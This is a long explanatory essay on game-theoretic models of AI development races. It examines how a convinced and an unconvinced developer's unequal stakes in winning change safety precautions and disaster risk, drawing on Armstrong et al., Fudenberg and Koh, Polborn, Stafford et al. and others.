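# Do unequal beliefs about the prize make an AI race more or less safe?

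## The race-to-the-bottom model and the stake in winning

In a race to the bottom, rivals lower their safety precautions in response to one another until none gains by lowering them further. In an AI race, the rivals are companies or states that want to build a very powerful system first, and the precautions are the tests and safeguards that slow them down. Researchers have been building small mathematical models of such races since at least 2013 to find out which conditions make a disaster more likely.

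Suppose two developers are racing to build advanced AI. One is sure that whoever builds it first will decide the future, while the other sees it as a useful product and would not mind much if its rival sold it first. This difference in beliefs could make the race safer or less safe. The first developer might slow down because nobody is pressing it hard, or, believing that everything depends on winning, it might take risks that a calmer company would refuse. Working out which is more likely requires a model that includes the value of winning as a quantity. The usual starting point is the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

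### Capability, safety and score

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, which is how fast it could build the AI with no precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety level affects this risk. For example, a team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.9 scores 0.6 and loses to a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.5, which scores 0.7. Everyone then faces a 50% chance of disaster.

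The more capable of two teams is the leader, the less capable one is the laggard, and the difference between their capabilities is the capability gap, Δ. Each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The larger μ is, the more capability matters relative to risk-taking. A team that drops every precaution gains one point, which is a tenth of the capability range if μ is 10, but more than any possible capability gap if μ is one half.

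A team values its own successful AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's successful AI at 1 − e. Armstrong and his co-authors call e "enmity", but "stake in winning" is a better name here because a team can have a high e without any ill will. The stake is how much worse a rival's success is than the team's own, as a share of how much worse a disaster would be. A team with e = 0 does not care who builds the AI, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, at which a firm regards another firm's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. The original paper leaves out values above 1, which would describe a team that prefers a disaster to its rival's success.

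The stake e can be calculated even when developers' payoffs are not scaled from 0 to 1, as real ones are not. Suppose both developers value a disaster at 0. If the convinced developer values its own success at 100 and its rival's at 10, its stake is (100 − 10)/100, or 0.9. If the developer with the useful product values its own success at 12 and its rival's at 10, its stake is 2/12, or about 0.17. Multiplying one developer's three figures by a thousand would not change its stake, because e is a ratio. Bova and colleagues find that scaling has no effect in their model either, when they add a pledge by all firms to give away part of any enormous profits. The pledge shrinks the winner's and the losers' payoffs by a common factor, which does not change how the firms behave, but it also narrows the difference between winning and losing, which makes them more careful.

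Fear of catastrophe also lowers the stake. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) adapted the model to two states that either race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C, where C can be larger than 1. In the terms above, the stake is W/(1 + C). With a winner-takes-all prize (W = 1), the stake is one half if a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good (C = 1), and one fifth if it is four times as bad (C = 4). In their formulas for when a state pauses, the prize and the catastrophe matter only through this ratio. So a state can have a low stake either because it places little value on the prize or because it thinks a catastrophe would be very bad.

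### What the teams know about each other

Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others do. The result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Armstrong and colleagues imagine teams reaching it step by step, each cutting its precautions a little in response to another team's last cut. The equilibrium depends on e, μ, the number of teams and, less obviously, what the teams know about capabilities. The paper solves three cases.

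Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. This sounds odd, but the authors thought it close to the situation of AI research in 2013, when people knew their budgets and staff but had little idea how hard the problem was. Let a team shave a small amount ε off its safety level. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, which is es. On the other side of the ledger, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has now added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain esε/μ equals the cost ε/n when

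s = μ/(en),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take full precautions. Four teams would stop at a safety level of one half.

Now let each team know its own capability, x, and nobody else's. Safety then depends on x:

s = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a ceiling of 1. For two teams with e = 1 this is x/2, so that a team with capability 1.2 chooses 0.6 and a team with capability 0.4 chooses 0.2. The weak team is the reckless one. It seldom wins, so the extra danger it accepts seldom costs it anything.

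When every capability is public, the leader wins, and what matters is how far ahead it is. Consider the laggard's position when the leader has chosen safety s. To overtake, the laggard must go just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff from doing so is about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking does not pay as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, and so the leader can afford

s = Δ/e

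and no more, up to the ceiling of 1. Take a gap of 0.5 and e = 1. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.7, the laggard could win with a level just under 0.2, which is dangerous but better, by its own lights, than the zero it gets from losing. At 0.5 the laggard could win only by dropping all precautions and making disaster certain, so it has nothing to gain. The stake in this calculation is the laggard's. That makes no difference while every team has the same e, but it matters once they differ.

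The following table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two teams with μ = 2. The last two columns give the chance of disaster averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| What the teams know | Safety level | One case, at e = 1 | Average chance of disaster, e = 1 | Average chance of disaster, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | μ/(en) | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | x/(en − e + 1) | 0.6 if x = 1.2 | 33% | 19% |
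| All capabilities | Δ/e | 0.5 if Δ = 0.5 | 42% | 23% |

As expected, lower stakes mean less danger. More surprisingly, the danger rises down the rows. A team that knows nothing can't tell how far ahead or behind its rivals are, so a small cut in precautions only slightly raises its chance of winning. A team that can see it is slightly behind knows that a slightly larger cut would win outright, and the leader has to guard against that.

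The difference between the last two rows grows as skill becomes more important. With private knowledge, a team takes big risks when its own capability is low, but it then wins only if all the others are weak too. The probability of that falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ as μ rises. With public knowledge, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close. This happens far more often, and its probability falls only in proportion to 1/μ. At μ = 10, for two teams with e = 1, the formulas give an average chance of disaster of 1.3% with private knowledge and 9.7% with public knowledge.

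The ranking of private and public knowledge can flip. At μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56% with private knowledge and 42% with public knowledge, so sharing information helps when skill and the stake both matter little. Complete ignorance remains the safest case throughout. It is doubtful how far these results apply to real races, because the model leaves nothing to chance once capabilities are set, so a laggard that knows the gap knows exactly how large a safety cut it needs. Roussel and colleagues let chance decide between leader and laggard, and they conjecture, without deriving it, that uncertainty about the gap would still make a mutual pause easier to sustain.

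### One stake for every team

All these results depend on the assumption by Armstrong and colleagues that every team has the same enmity e towards every other team. This assumption rules out the two developers in the example. They mention different levels of enmity only in a footnote, as one of several possible refinements to the model.

Later work has mostly kept the assumption. Bova and colleagues use one e for all firms. Roussel and colleagues give both states the same W and the same C, and leave unequal beliefs about the cost of catastrophe to future research. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) explicitly assume that both countries perceive the same benefit from moving first and the same risks from haste. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which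 models two players racing to build AI of human-level generality, does include a variant with differing beliefs. However, it assumes the difference rather than deriving it, and those beliefs concern the chance that the AI turns out misaligned, not the value of winning.

This omission may matter. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate two forces that make laboratories hurry: each wants the prize, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the illustrative scenario, three competing laboratories finish the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, whereas under a common rule they would take 69. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap in the probability of catastrophe between these two cases if that probability is 75% at full speed, and 69% of the gap if it is 25%. These figures drop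 to 65% and 44% when averaged over the order in which the two forces are removed. Gan presents the inputs as a scenario, not as estimates, so the individual percentages deserve little weight. Even so, when the desire to win has such a large effect in a model, it is unwise to assume without checking that every laboratory wants to win equally.

The extension gives each team i its own stake, eᵢ, so that it values a rival's success at 1 − eᵢ, and leaves everything else unchanged. This model is easy to write down but harder to solve, because the formulas above contain a single e and do not show which team's stake to use.

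### Why a difference in belief can stand in for a difference in values

The two developers disagree about what AI will do, whereas e describes how much a team minds losing. Getting from one to the other takes a short calculation. Let each developer give some probability p to the view that AI is decisive, in which case its stake is 1, and the remaining probability to the view that AI is an ordinary product, in which case its stake is 0.1. Its own success still counts as 1 and a disaster as 0. Averaged over the two possibilities, the developer acts as if its stake were

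e = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.1.

A developer with p = 0.9 has a stake of 0.91, and one with p = 0.1 has a stake of 0.19. Someone who saw only their choices could not distinguish them from two developers who agree about what AI will do but differ in how much they care who owns it.

The economist Robin Hanson gives the general reason in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*. In standard decision theory, an agent adds up products of probability and utility, so scaling a probability up and the matching utility down leaves every decision the same. Morris (2008) points out in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* that economists have nonetheless readily let people differ in their utilities but been unwilling to let them differ in their starting probabilities, even though Savage's theory of expected utility, one of the foundations of the field, makes both personal. One exception is *Slow persuasion*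 (2019), a paper about a principal who decides how much information to give an agent. It drops the assumption of shared starting beliefs and finds that its earlier results on conflicting interests still hold. It then studies the special case in which the conflict comes entirely from differing beliefs.

The substitution has limits. Hanson himself insists that calling an event unlikely is different from calling it unimportant, and that people are usually clear about which they mean. In a race, the difference matters when news arrives. A developer that expects only a useful product may change its mind after a striking demonstration, which would sharply raise its stake. The same demonstration would not change the stake of a developer that already understands what AI can do and does not care who controls it. The calculation above therefore holds only for a single choice of safety level, made while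 beliefs are fixed. It also covers only disagreement about what winning is worth. A developer that believes cutting corners is harmless misjudges the link between s and disaster, and no value of e can represent that mistake.

Both sides must also know that they disagree, and keep disagreeing. Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that if two rational people start from the same beliefs and differ only in the information they have since received, their estimates cannot remain apart once those estimates are common knowledge between them, because each treats the other's estimate as evidence. *Game Theory* (2015), an open-access textbook by Giacomo Bonanno, explains the result. An open and lasting disagreement about the prize therefore requires developers who started from different beliefs or who do not reason as the theorem assumes. Hanson thinks disagreement that comes from different starting beliefs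 is hard to defend as rational, since each party would have to suppose that its own starting beliefs had some special origin. But he also says that people knowingly disagree all the time, both in laboratory experiments and in ordinary life. A model of how leaders behave can therefore include such disagreement even if it is not rational.

### Conviction and capability

In the model, how much a developer cares about winning is independent of how capable it is. Capability enters the score and so affects who wins, while the stake enters only the payoffs and affects how much a team will risk to win. The convinced side, meaning the developer or state that thinks winning is worth far more than its rival does, may therefore be the leader or the laggard.

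A difference in capability alone can also lead one state to race while the other pauses. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. Suppose W and C both equal 1, so that each state has a stake of one half, and the leader has a 73% chance of winning when both make the same choice (a gap of 0.2, with technological uncertainty also at 0.2). By the paper's formulas, the leader then prefers to pause even if the laggard races, as it would at any cost of catastrophe above about 0.70. The laggard prefers to race even if the leader pauses, and would stop only at a cost above about 1.57. An observer might think the laggard wants the prize more, although both want it equally.

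Outside the model, a developer's beliefs about the prize affect its capability. A company that expects AI to decide the future will buy more chips and hire more researchers than one that expects a useful product, and after some years it may well be ahead for that reason. Abraham and colleagues criticise the original model for not accounting for the incentives behind competitors' investment decisions. The criticism is fair, since the teams receive their capabilities by chance and choose only how careful to be. But this simplification is useful for comparing unequal beliefs, because a single developer's stake can be raised or lowered without changing its place in the race.

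## The case that an unconvinced rival lets the leader slow down

Suppose the leading developer expects AI to decide the future, while its rival, some way behind, sees AI as a useful product. The leader has strong reason to be careful, since a disaster would destroy everything it hopes to win. It cuts precautions only to keep a more reckless rival from finishing first. But a rival that doesn't much mind coming second has little reason to be reckless, so the leader can take its time.

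Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this argument when all capabilities are public, although they did not derive the result. The derivation below extends their model by giving the leader a stake of e₁ and the laggard a stake of e₂.

### What the laggard would risk to overtake

The laggard faces the same choice as when stakes were equal, except that its own stake, e₂, now sets what it gets by staying behind. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the laggard overtakes only if

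s − Δ > (1 − e₂)s,

which is the same as s > Δ/e₂. The leader is secure at

s = Δ/e₂,

or at full precautions if the formula gives more than 1.

Suppose the gap is 0.3 and the laggard's stake is 0.4. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.9, the laggard could win with a level just under 0.6, for an expected payoff just under 0.6. Staying behind would give it only 0.54, so it would overtake. If the leader chose 0.75 instead, the laggard would expect 0.45 from staying behind and slightly less from overtaking, so it would stay behind.

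The leader's own stake does not appear in the formula, so a leader with a stake of 1 chooses the same safety level as one with a stake of 0.1. Whatever safety level the laggard picks, the leader can win with a level Δ higher, up to the ceiling of 1. Winning results in a safer AI than the laggard would have built, which the leader would want even if it did not care who won.

The next table shows what the laggard's stake does when the gap is 0.3.

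| Laggard's stake, e₂ | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.3 or less | 1 | 0% |

Halving the laggard's stake raises the leader's safety level as much as doubling the capability gap would, until the leader reaches full precautions. This resembles what economists call the discouragement effect, in which a weaker or less interested competitor spends less and so lets the stronger one spend less too. But the leader has to know the laggard's stake, because if it guesses too low, it will be too careful and lose.

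The risk of disaster depends heavily on which developer is behind. In the earlier example, the convinced developer has a stake of 0.9 and the other has a stake of 0.17. If the convinced developer leads by 0.3, it takes full precautions. If it trails by 0.3, the unconvinced leader has to drop to a safety level of 0.33, and the chance of disaster is 67%. With μ = 2, the chance of disaster averaged over all possible gaps is about 8% when the unconvinced developer is behind and 38% when the convinced one is.

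The leader's safety level doesn't depend on why the laggard's stake is low. A laggard that finds AI dull is just as unwilling to take risks to overtake the leader as one that finds it terrifying.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a similar result with a separate model of when racing states deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safer. If the competitors are only moderately adversarial, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. But this condition concerns the hostility between the competitors, not a difference in how much each wants to win.

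### Which equilibrium the developers reach

Δ/e₂ is the highest safety level the leader can sustain, but lower levels can be equilibria too. The leader will be as careful as it can while still winning, so its safety level is exactly Δ above the laggard's (assuming the leader wins ties). A laggard that will lose anyway gets the same payoff whatever its own safety level. If it takes no precautions, the leader can't go above Δ. Every safety level for the leader from Δ to Δ/e₂ is therefore an equilibrium. With a gap of 0.3 and a laggard's stake of 0.4, this range runs from 0.3 to 0.75, and the chance of disaster could be anywhere from 70% down to 25%. When the laggard's stake is 1, the leader's only equilibrium level is Δ.

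Both developers prefer the safest of these equilibria. In the example, moving from the most dangerous to the safest raises the leader's payoff from 0.3 to 0.75 and the laggard's from 0.18 to 0.45.

There is also a reason to expect the laggard not to stand in the way. Compare a laggard that takes no precautions with one that chooses 0.45:

- If the leader's level is 0.3 or less, the laggard loses either way and gets the same payoff.
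- If the leader's level is above 0.3 and no higher than 0.75, the reckless laggard wins and causes a certain disaster, while the careful one loses and gets 60% of the leader's safety level.
- If the leader's level is above 0.75, the laggard wins either way, but only the careful one has an AI that might work.

So 0.45 is never worse for the laggard than any lower level of precaution, including none, and it is sometimes better. Game theorists call these lower levels weakly dominated, and if the laggard avoids them, only the safest equilibrium remains.

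The model in Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) also has more than one equilibrium. Polborn cites the economist Jack Hirshleifer's argument that players in such games will naturally coordinate on the best equilibrium, and adds that only the best one remains if they move one after another. The same is true in the extended model when the leader moves first. The leader picks 0.75, and the laggard sees this and stays behind.

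A laggard that could bind itself first to full precautions would do even better. The leader would then take full precautions too and still win, and the laggard's payoff would rise from 0.45 to 0.6. The promise has to be binding because the leader would know that, against a fully careful leader, the laggard could get almost 0.7 by breaking its word and overtaking.

### When waiting has a price

A critic could object that the leader takes full precautions only because, in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team's payoff never depends on when the AI arrives. A team with no rival would take full precautions for the same reason. A real company pays for staff and chips while it tests, and earns nothing from a product it has not released. Polborn also finds that a single developer would be safer than two, but his model is similar in that a more powerful AI is useful only for beating competitors.

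The objection is correct about the last row of the table, but most of the argument still holds. Suppose the leader loses enough by waiting that it would choose a safety level of 0.8 if it had no rival. If it still prefers winning to losing and the laggard's calculation is unchanged, it will choose 0.8 or Δ/e₂, whichever is lower. With a gap of 0.3, the chance of disaster is still 70% when the laggard's stake is 1 and 25% when it is 0.4. Below a stake of 0.375, the chance stays at 20% however little the laggard cares, because the remaining risk comes from the leader's impatience rather than from competition.

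The size of this benefit depends on how impatient the leader is. If the leader would choose a level of care of only 0.25 without a rival, it is already less careful than the most determined laggard could force it to be, so the laggard's stake has no effect. Gan likewise counts discounting, the preference for earlier rewards over later ones, as a source of pressure separate from the contest for the prize and the shared danger. The opposite case covers why a developer without a rival might take large risks.

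### A leader that waits for safety research

A better model would give waiting a downside from the start. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) provide one in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which asks when profit-seeking firms would voluntarily "pace the frontier". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to do so in the same month that they wrote the paper.

At every moment, two firms each choose how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the level safety research has reached. When that firm is above this threshold, both firms face a hazard, meaning the rate at which a disaster arrives given that none has happened yet. The hazard can rise with the distance above the threshold, and a disaster ends both firms' profits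 for good.

Until then, a firm with capability Aᵢ earns profits at the rate

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ),

where Aⱼ is its rival's capability. The firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. Development has no direct cost, so the price of a pause is the growth in profits that the firm gives up.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of playing this game. In the first, both firms race at full speed forever. In the second, which they call pacing, the firm that is behind still races until it catches up. The firm ahead advances to its preferred distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. That distance may be zero, in which case it pauses at once. Once the firms are level, they pause if they are not too far above the threshold, and when safety research reaches them, they advance together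 at the speed of that research.

Whether pacing or racing is an equilibrium depends on the paper's "effective hazard", the constant hazard at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise. The middle column of the table gives the ranges for α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing; firms that start level on the threshold never pace forever |
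| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing |

Each cutoff is the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down to the speed of safety research. If both firms slow down, each gives up (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's slower progress offsets part of the loss. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α. When the hazard is below the first cutoff, the firms lose less by accepting the danger than by slowing down together. When it is above the second, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will.

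In the middle range, the leader's decision depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which the leader starts exactly on the threshold and the follower slightly behind. If the leader races at once, its expected profits are 0.345 per unit of its initial rate of profit. If it waits for a rival that will then resume racing, they are 0.340, so it races. By the same formulas, if it waits for a rival that will then pace, they are about 0.370, so it slows down, even though the rival races during the wait in both cases.

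This supports the idea that a leader can afford to wait even when waiting costs money. Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But a leader that starts far above the threshold races forever, because its existing AI remains dangerous during a pause and safety research would take too long to catch up. Secrecy makes pacing harder. If rivals see a firm's progress only after a delay, a firm that breaks away at full speed builds a lead of (1 − g) times that delay before anyone can respond. For mid-range hazards, firms can then sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough.

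The two firms in the main model have identical payoff functions, so neither is more convinced than the other. One later result lets profits differ between firms. When the firms start level on the threshold and the hazard is low enough to make a return to racing a credible threat, they can pace together forever if and only if each values pacing together at least as highly as racing together.

This condition is less encouraging when beliefs are unequal. Suppose the convinced firm has α = 2 and β = 1, the unconvinced firm has half of each, and g stays at 0.5. If the hazard is a constant 0.4 above the threshold, the unconvinced firm would rather pace, since it gives up growth of only 0.25. The convinced firm gives up 0.5 and would rather race, so permanent pacing fails no matter how willing the unconvinced firm is.

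The formula Δ/e₂ also gives reason for caution. With a gap of 0.03, even a laggard with a stake of 0.17 forces the leader down to a safety level of 0.18. An unconvinced rival lets the leader slow down when the leader is already well ahead, but only very little when the two are nearly level.

### A rival that leaves the race

A developer that cares little about winning might not take part at all, which would leave fewer firms competing. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study the effect of having fewer competitors in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, using a model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each firm in the model divides its limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what they call "doom".

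They find that when the same total resources are divided among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of doom. With fewer firms, it arrives later and the risk is lower. A rival that loses interest and leaves should therefore slow the race, at least if its resources do not go to firms that spend them on speed.

A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the risk is so high that the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda's explanation, published by UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the authors work, is that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

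An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a firm values winning at 1, losing at 0 and a disaster at −2, and the race carries a 50% chance of disaster whether or not the firm joins. Achieving AGI is then worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2, or −0.5, so the firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if the firm stays out, its expected payoff is −1. If it joins and has a one-in-five chance of winning when no disaster happens, its expected payoff is −0.9, so it joins.

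An unconvinced firm has less reason to join. If it values winning at only 0.1, joining raises its expected payoff by 0.01 instead of 0.1, so a small cost of taking part would be enough to keep it out. One firm's lack of interest can also slow the race for the others in this way.

More money per firm always speeds up AGI in this model, but its effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because a firm can then spend more on both safety and speed. In the same model, a firm that convincingly commits to a slower and safer course should lead its competitors to slow down. This is close to the binding promise that would help the laggard in Armstrong and colleagues' extended model.

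### When every competitor's AI can cause the disaster

The result with known capabilities relies on the assumption that a laggard's carelessness does no harm once the laggard has lost. When Polborn drops this assumption and lets the players value the prize differently, an unconvinced rival no longer helps.

In his model every player ends up with a working product, and the most dangerous product sets the risk for everyone. Players choose how far to loosen the restrictions on their AI. Looser restrictions make the AI stronger in the later competition, but if anyone passes a threshold that nobody knows in advance, a catastrophe hits them all. A player that is more careful than its rival is therefore no safer, and it could improve its chance of winning by loosening its restrictions to match. So in every equilibrium where players do not randomise, they all choose the same level of restriction,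 even if one of them hardly wants the prize.

The player that values the prize most alone determines which levels of strength can be equilibria, because it gains the most from going further than the others. Suppose there are two players and risk rises in proportion to an AI's strength, as in Polborn's numerical example. Suppose also that the chance of winning depends on the cube of each AI's strength. If both players value the prize at a hundredth of their loss from a catastrophe, his formula gives a 0.7% chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium. If one player values it at a tenth, the chance is 6.7%, whether the other values it at a tenth or a hundredth. If strength is more decisive, so that the chance of winning depends on its thirtieth power, the 6.7% rises to 42%.

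In Polborn's model, the unconvinced player keeps up with the convinced one partly because loosening restrictions costs no money. If a stronger AI also cost money to build, Polborn finds that players who value winning considerably less than the most eager ones may stay behind them. He does not work out whether the eager players would then slow down.

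## The case that the convinced side becomes reckless

An unconvinced rival can make a race less intense, but the convinced developer is still racing. If that developer is behind, it has a reason to gamble. It may also take large risks when it sees no rival, and a more cautious competitor may then follow it.

Little of this can happen in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The convinced laggard can only threaten to take risks, because the leader lowers its own safety level to Δ/e₂ and always stays ahead. When luck helps decide the race, a laggard can act on that threat.

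### A convinced laggard gambles

Stafford and colleagues imagine two states racing to use a new technology for a decisive military or political advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. Both states can see both levels, and either level may rise by chance after each round. In every round, each state either waits or deploys a version of the technology that it knows how to build. More powerful versions are more likely to win. But a state understands its most advanced version least, so that version is also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Only a state at level 3 can deploy without risking a disaster.

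A state gets 0 if it wins, −e if its rival wins and −1 if there is a disaster. The stake in winning is therefore again e, which is always below 1.

When the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, both can deploy the weaker version. Each attempt ends the race with probability w, in either victory or disaster. Otherwise the attempt fails harmlessly and the race goes on. The chance that an attempt causes a disaster is δ₀ for the laggard but only δ₁ for the leader, which knows more about the technology.

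Suppose the leader is already deploying, and knowledge grows so slowly that the laggard can ignore its chance of catching up. Somebody's attempt will decide the race sooner or later, so the laggard compares how much each kind of attempt costs it on average. Its own attempt costs δ₀, since winning costs nothing. The leader's attempt costs δ₁ for the danger plus e(w − δ₁) for the chance that the leader wins. The laggard therefore deploys if

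e(w − δ₁) > δ₀ − δ₁.

In one of the paper's illustrations, δ₀ is 11% and δ₁ is 1%. If w is 14%, the laggard gambles when its stake is above about 0.77. A convinced laggard with a stake of 0.9 would gamble, and an unconvinced one with a stake of 0.17 would wait. If the leader keeps deploying either way, the chance of disaster is 7% when the laggard waits and 43% when it gambles. Stafford and his co-authors give both states the same e, but only the laggard's e matters here.

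Their general result depends on the stake multiplied by w. They prove it for cases where δ₁ is low enough, δ₀ is in an intermediate range, and knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough.

| Stake × w | What the laggard does while behind | What happens to the risk if it catches up |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2δ₁ | Waits | There is none, because both states wait for level 3 |
| Between 2δ₁ and a threshold τ | Waits | It rises |
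| Above τ | Deploys | It falls |

The first cutoff comes from the case where the two states are level. If both wait, each has an even chance of losing and expects to lose e/2. A single attempt adds a danger of δ₁ and has a chance w of ending the wait, so neither state deploys while we/2 is at most δ₁. The second cutoff, τ, depends on the other quantities in the model. Since e is below 1, no stake is high enough to make the laggard gamble if w is below τ, so a laggard with almost no chance of success waits however convinced it is.

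The paper gives the example of two countries that might trail the United States in developing a new weapon. Britain would be unlikely to give up safety to catch up, whereas Russia might take more risk to have the weapon first.

A convinced laggard is also harder to deter. In another illustration, a laggard with a stake of 0.3 can hold back once its attempt would carry a disaster risk of about 17%. With a stake of 0.6, the risk must be higher before it holds back. Safety research can therefore increase the total risk. If it reduces the danger of the laggard's best version from just above the level at which the laggard holds back to just below it, the laggard starts deploying.

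The laggard's gamble also changes the leader's choice. With the figures above, a leader that stood aside while the laggard kept trying would face a 79% chance of disaster. Deploying as well would cut this to 43%, because the leader's attempts are safer and may end the race first. So even a leader that doesn't care who wins would deploy.

On the other hand, a convinced laggard may wait if the leader does too. Suppose the laggard's stake is 0.9 and both states wait until one of them learns more. Half the time the leader reaches level 3 and wins, and the laggard loses 0.9. Half the time the laggard catches up, and its expected loss is then about 0.49. Its average loss from waiting is 0.70, which is less than the 0.79 it would expect to lose by deploying, so it waits. But the leader prefers this arrangement only if its own stake is below about 0.15.

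The leader might instead share some of its discoveries in exchange for the laggard's agreement not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Stafford and Trager (2022) study this bargain in *The IAEA Solution*. They find that when the rewards for being first are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is very far behind can't credibly threaten to resume racing, so the leader has no reason to keep its side of the bargain.

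Stafford and colleagues find much the same pattern when there are more than two states, when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, and when no level of knowledge is perfectly safe. They do not let states learn faster by working harder, or let a leader win just by getting far enough ahead. They expect that if a leader could win that way, corner-cutting would peak around when the laggard is about to give up.

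### A believer without a rival

A laggard gambles because a rival is ahead of it. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) gives a way to calculate how much risk a firm would take with no rival to beat. In the model, two firms develop a technology at the same constant speed until they choose to stop, so t measures both time and capability. Stopping is permanent, unlike the pauses in their work on pacing. While either firm is still developing, both face a hazard λ(t) of a disaster that would end all profits, and this hazard depends on the capability of the more advanced firm. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard ends and each keeps earning from what it has built.

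Take a firm whose rival never got beyond the starting point, so that it is in effect a monopolist. If it stops now, it keeps its current profits, π, forever. If it develops for a little longer, its future profits grow at the proportional rate π′/π, but it risks losing them all at the rate λ. It stops when the first rate has fallen to the second:

π′(t)/π(t) = λ(t).

This rule doesn't depend on the discount rate, because the firm earns profits while it develops instead of waiting for them. A patient monopolist therefore stops no earlier than an impatient one.

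To illustrate how much risk this can mean, suppose profits are (1 + t)^a and the hazard stays at 0.05. Profits then grow at the rate a/(1 + t), and the firm stops at t = 20a − 1.

| Belief about profits | Stops at | Profits by then | Cumulative risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | t = 19 | 20 times the starting level | 61% |
| a = 2 | t = 39 | 1,600 times the starting level | 86% |

The two firms start with the same profits, agree about the hazard, and have no competitors. The second takes more risk only because it expects capability to stay profitable for longer.

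Adding a competitor cannot make the race end sooner. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, in every equilibrium, the more advanced firm goes at least as far as the monopolist would. They assume that a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from a firm's own progress. The last firm to stop is never behind its rival, so under this assumption it has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist would.

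They also find an upper limit, the point at which a firm would stop even if its rival had stopped right beside it in the race. Neither firm goes beyond that point if each sees immediately when the other stops and both know that the other is rational. The limit disappears if firms can resume development after stopping.

One of their examples shows how much competition can add between these two limits. Each firm's prize grows at a rate of 0.3 with its own capability, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. If the firms always split the market evenly, their formulas give a stopping point of 1.0 and a cumulative risk of 22%. If market shares depend moderately on relative capability, the more advanced firm stops between 1.9 and 3.5, and the cumulative risk is between 44% and 78%.

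Both firms have the same profit function throughout the paper. Unequal beliefs can be examined by placing the two firms from the invented example in the same race and assuming that neither firm's capability affects the other's profits. The convinced firm (a = 2) would develop until t = 39. The unconvinced firm would have stopped at 19 on its own, but in this race stopping then would sacrifice further profit growth without reducing the danger, because the hazard depends on the firm in front. It would therefore also continue until 39, and face a risk of 86% instead of 61%.

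### A rival that may never stop

In that example, the unconvinced firm knows how far its rival will go. Suspecting that the rival will never stop may be enough. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too, and he said he thought so. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

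Fudenberg and Koh model this problem with two firms that would each stop at once if they knew the other had stopped. Each firm thinks there is some chance that its rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. Such a rival need not be irrational, because a developer that expects its profits to grow faster than the hazard forever would also never stop. When one firm stops, the other finds out only after a random delay.

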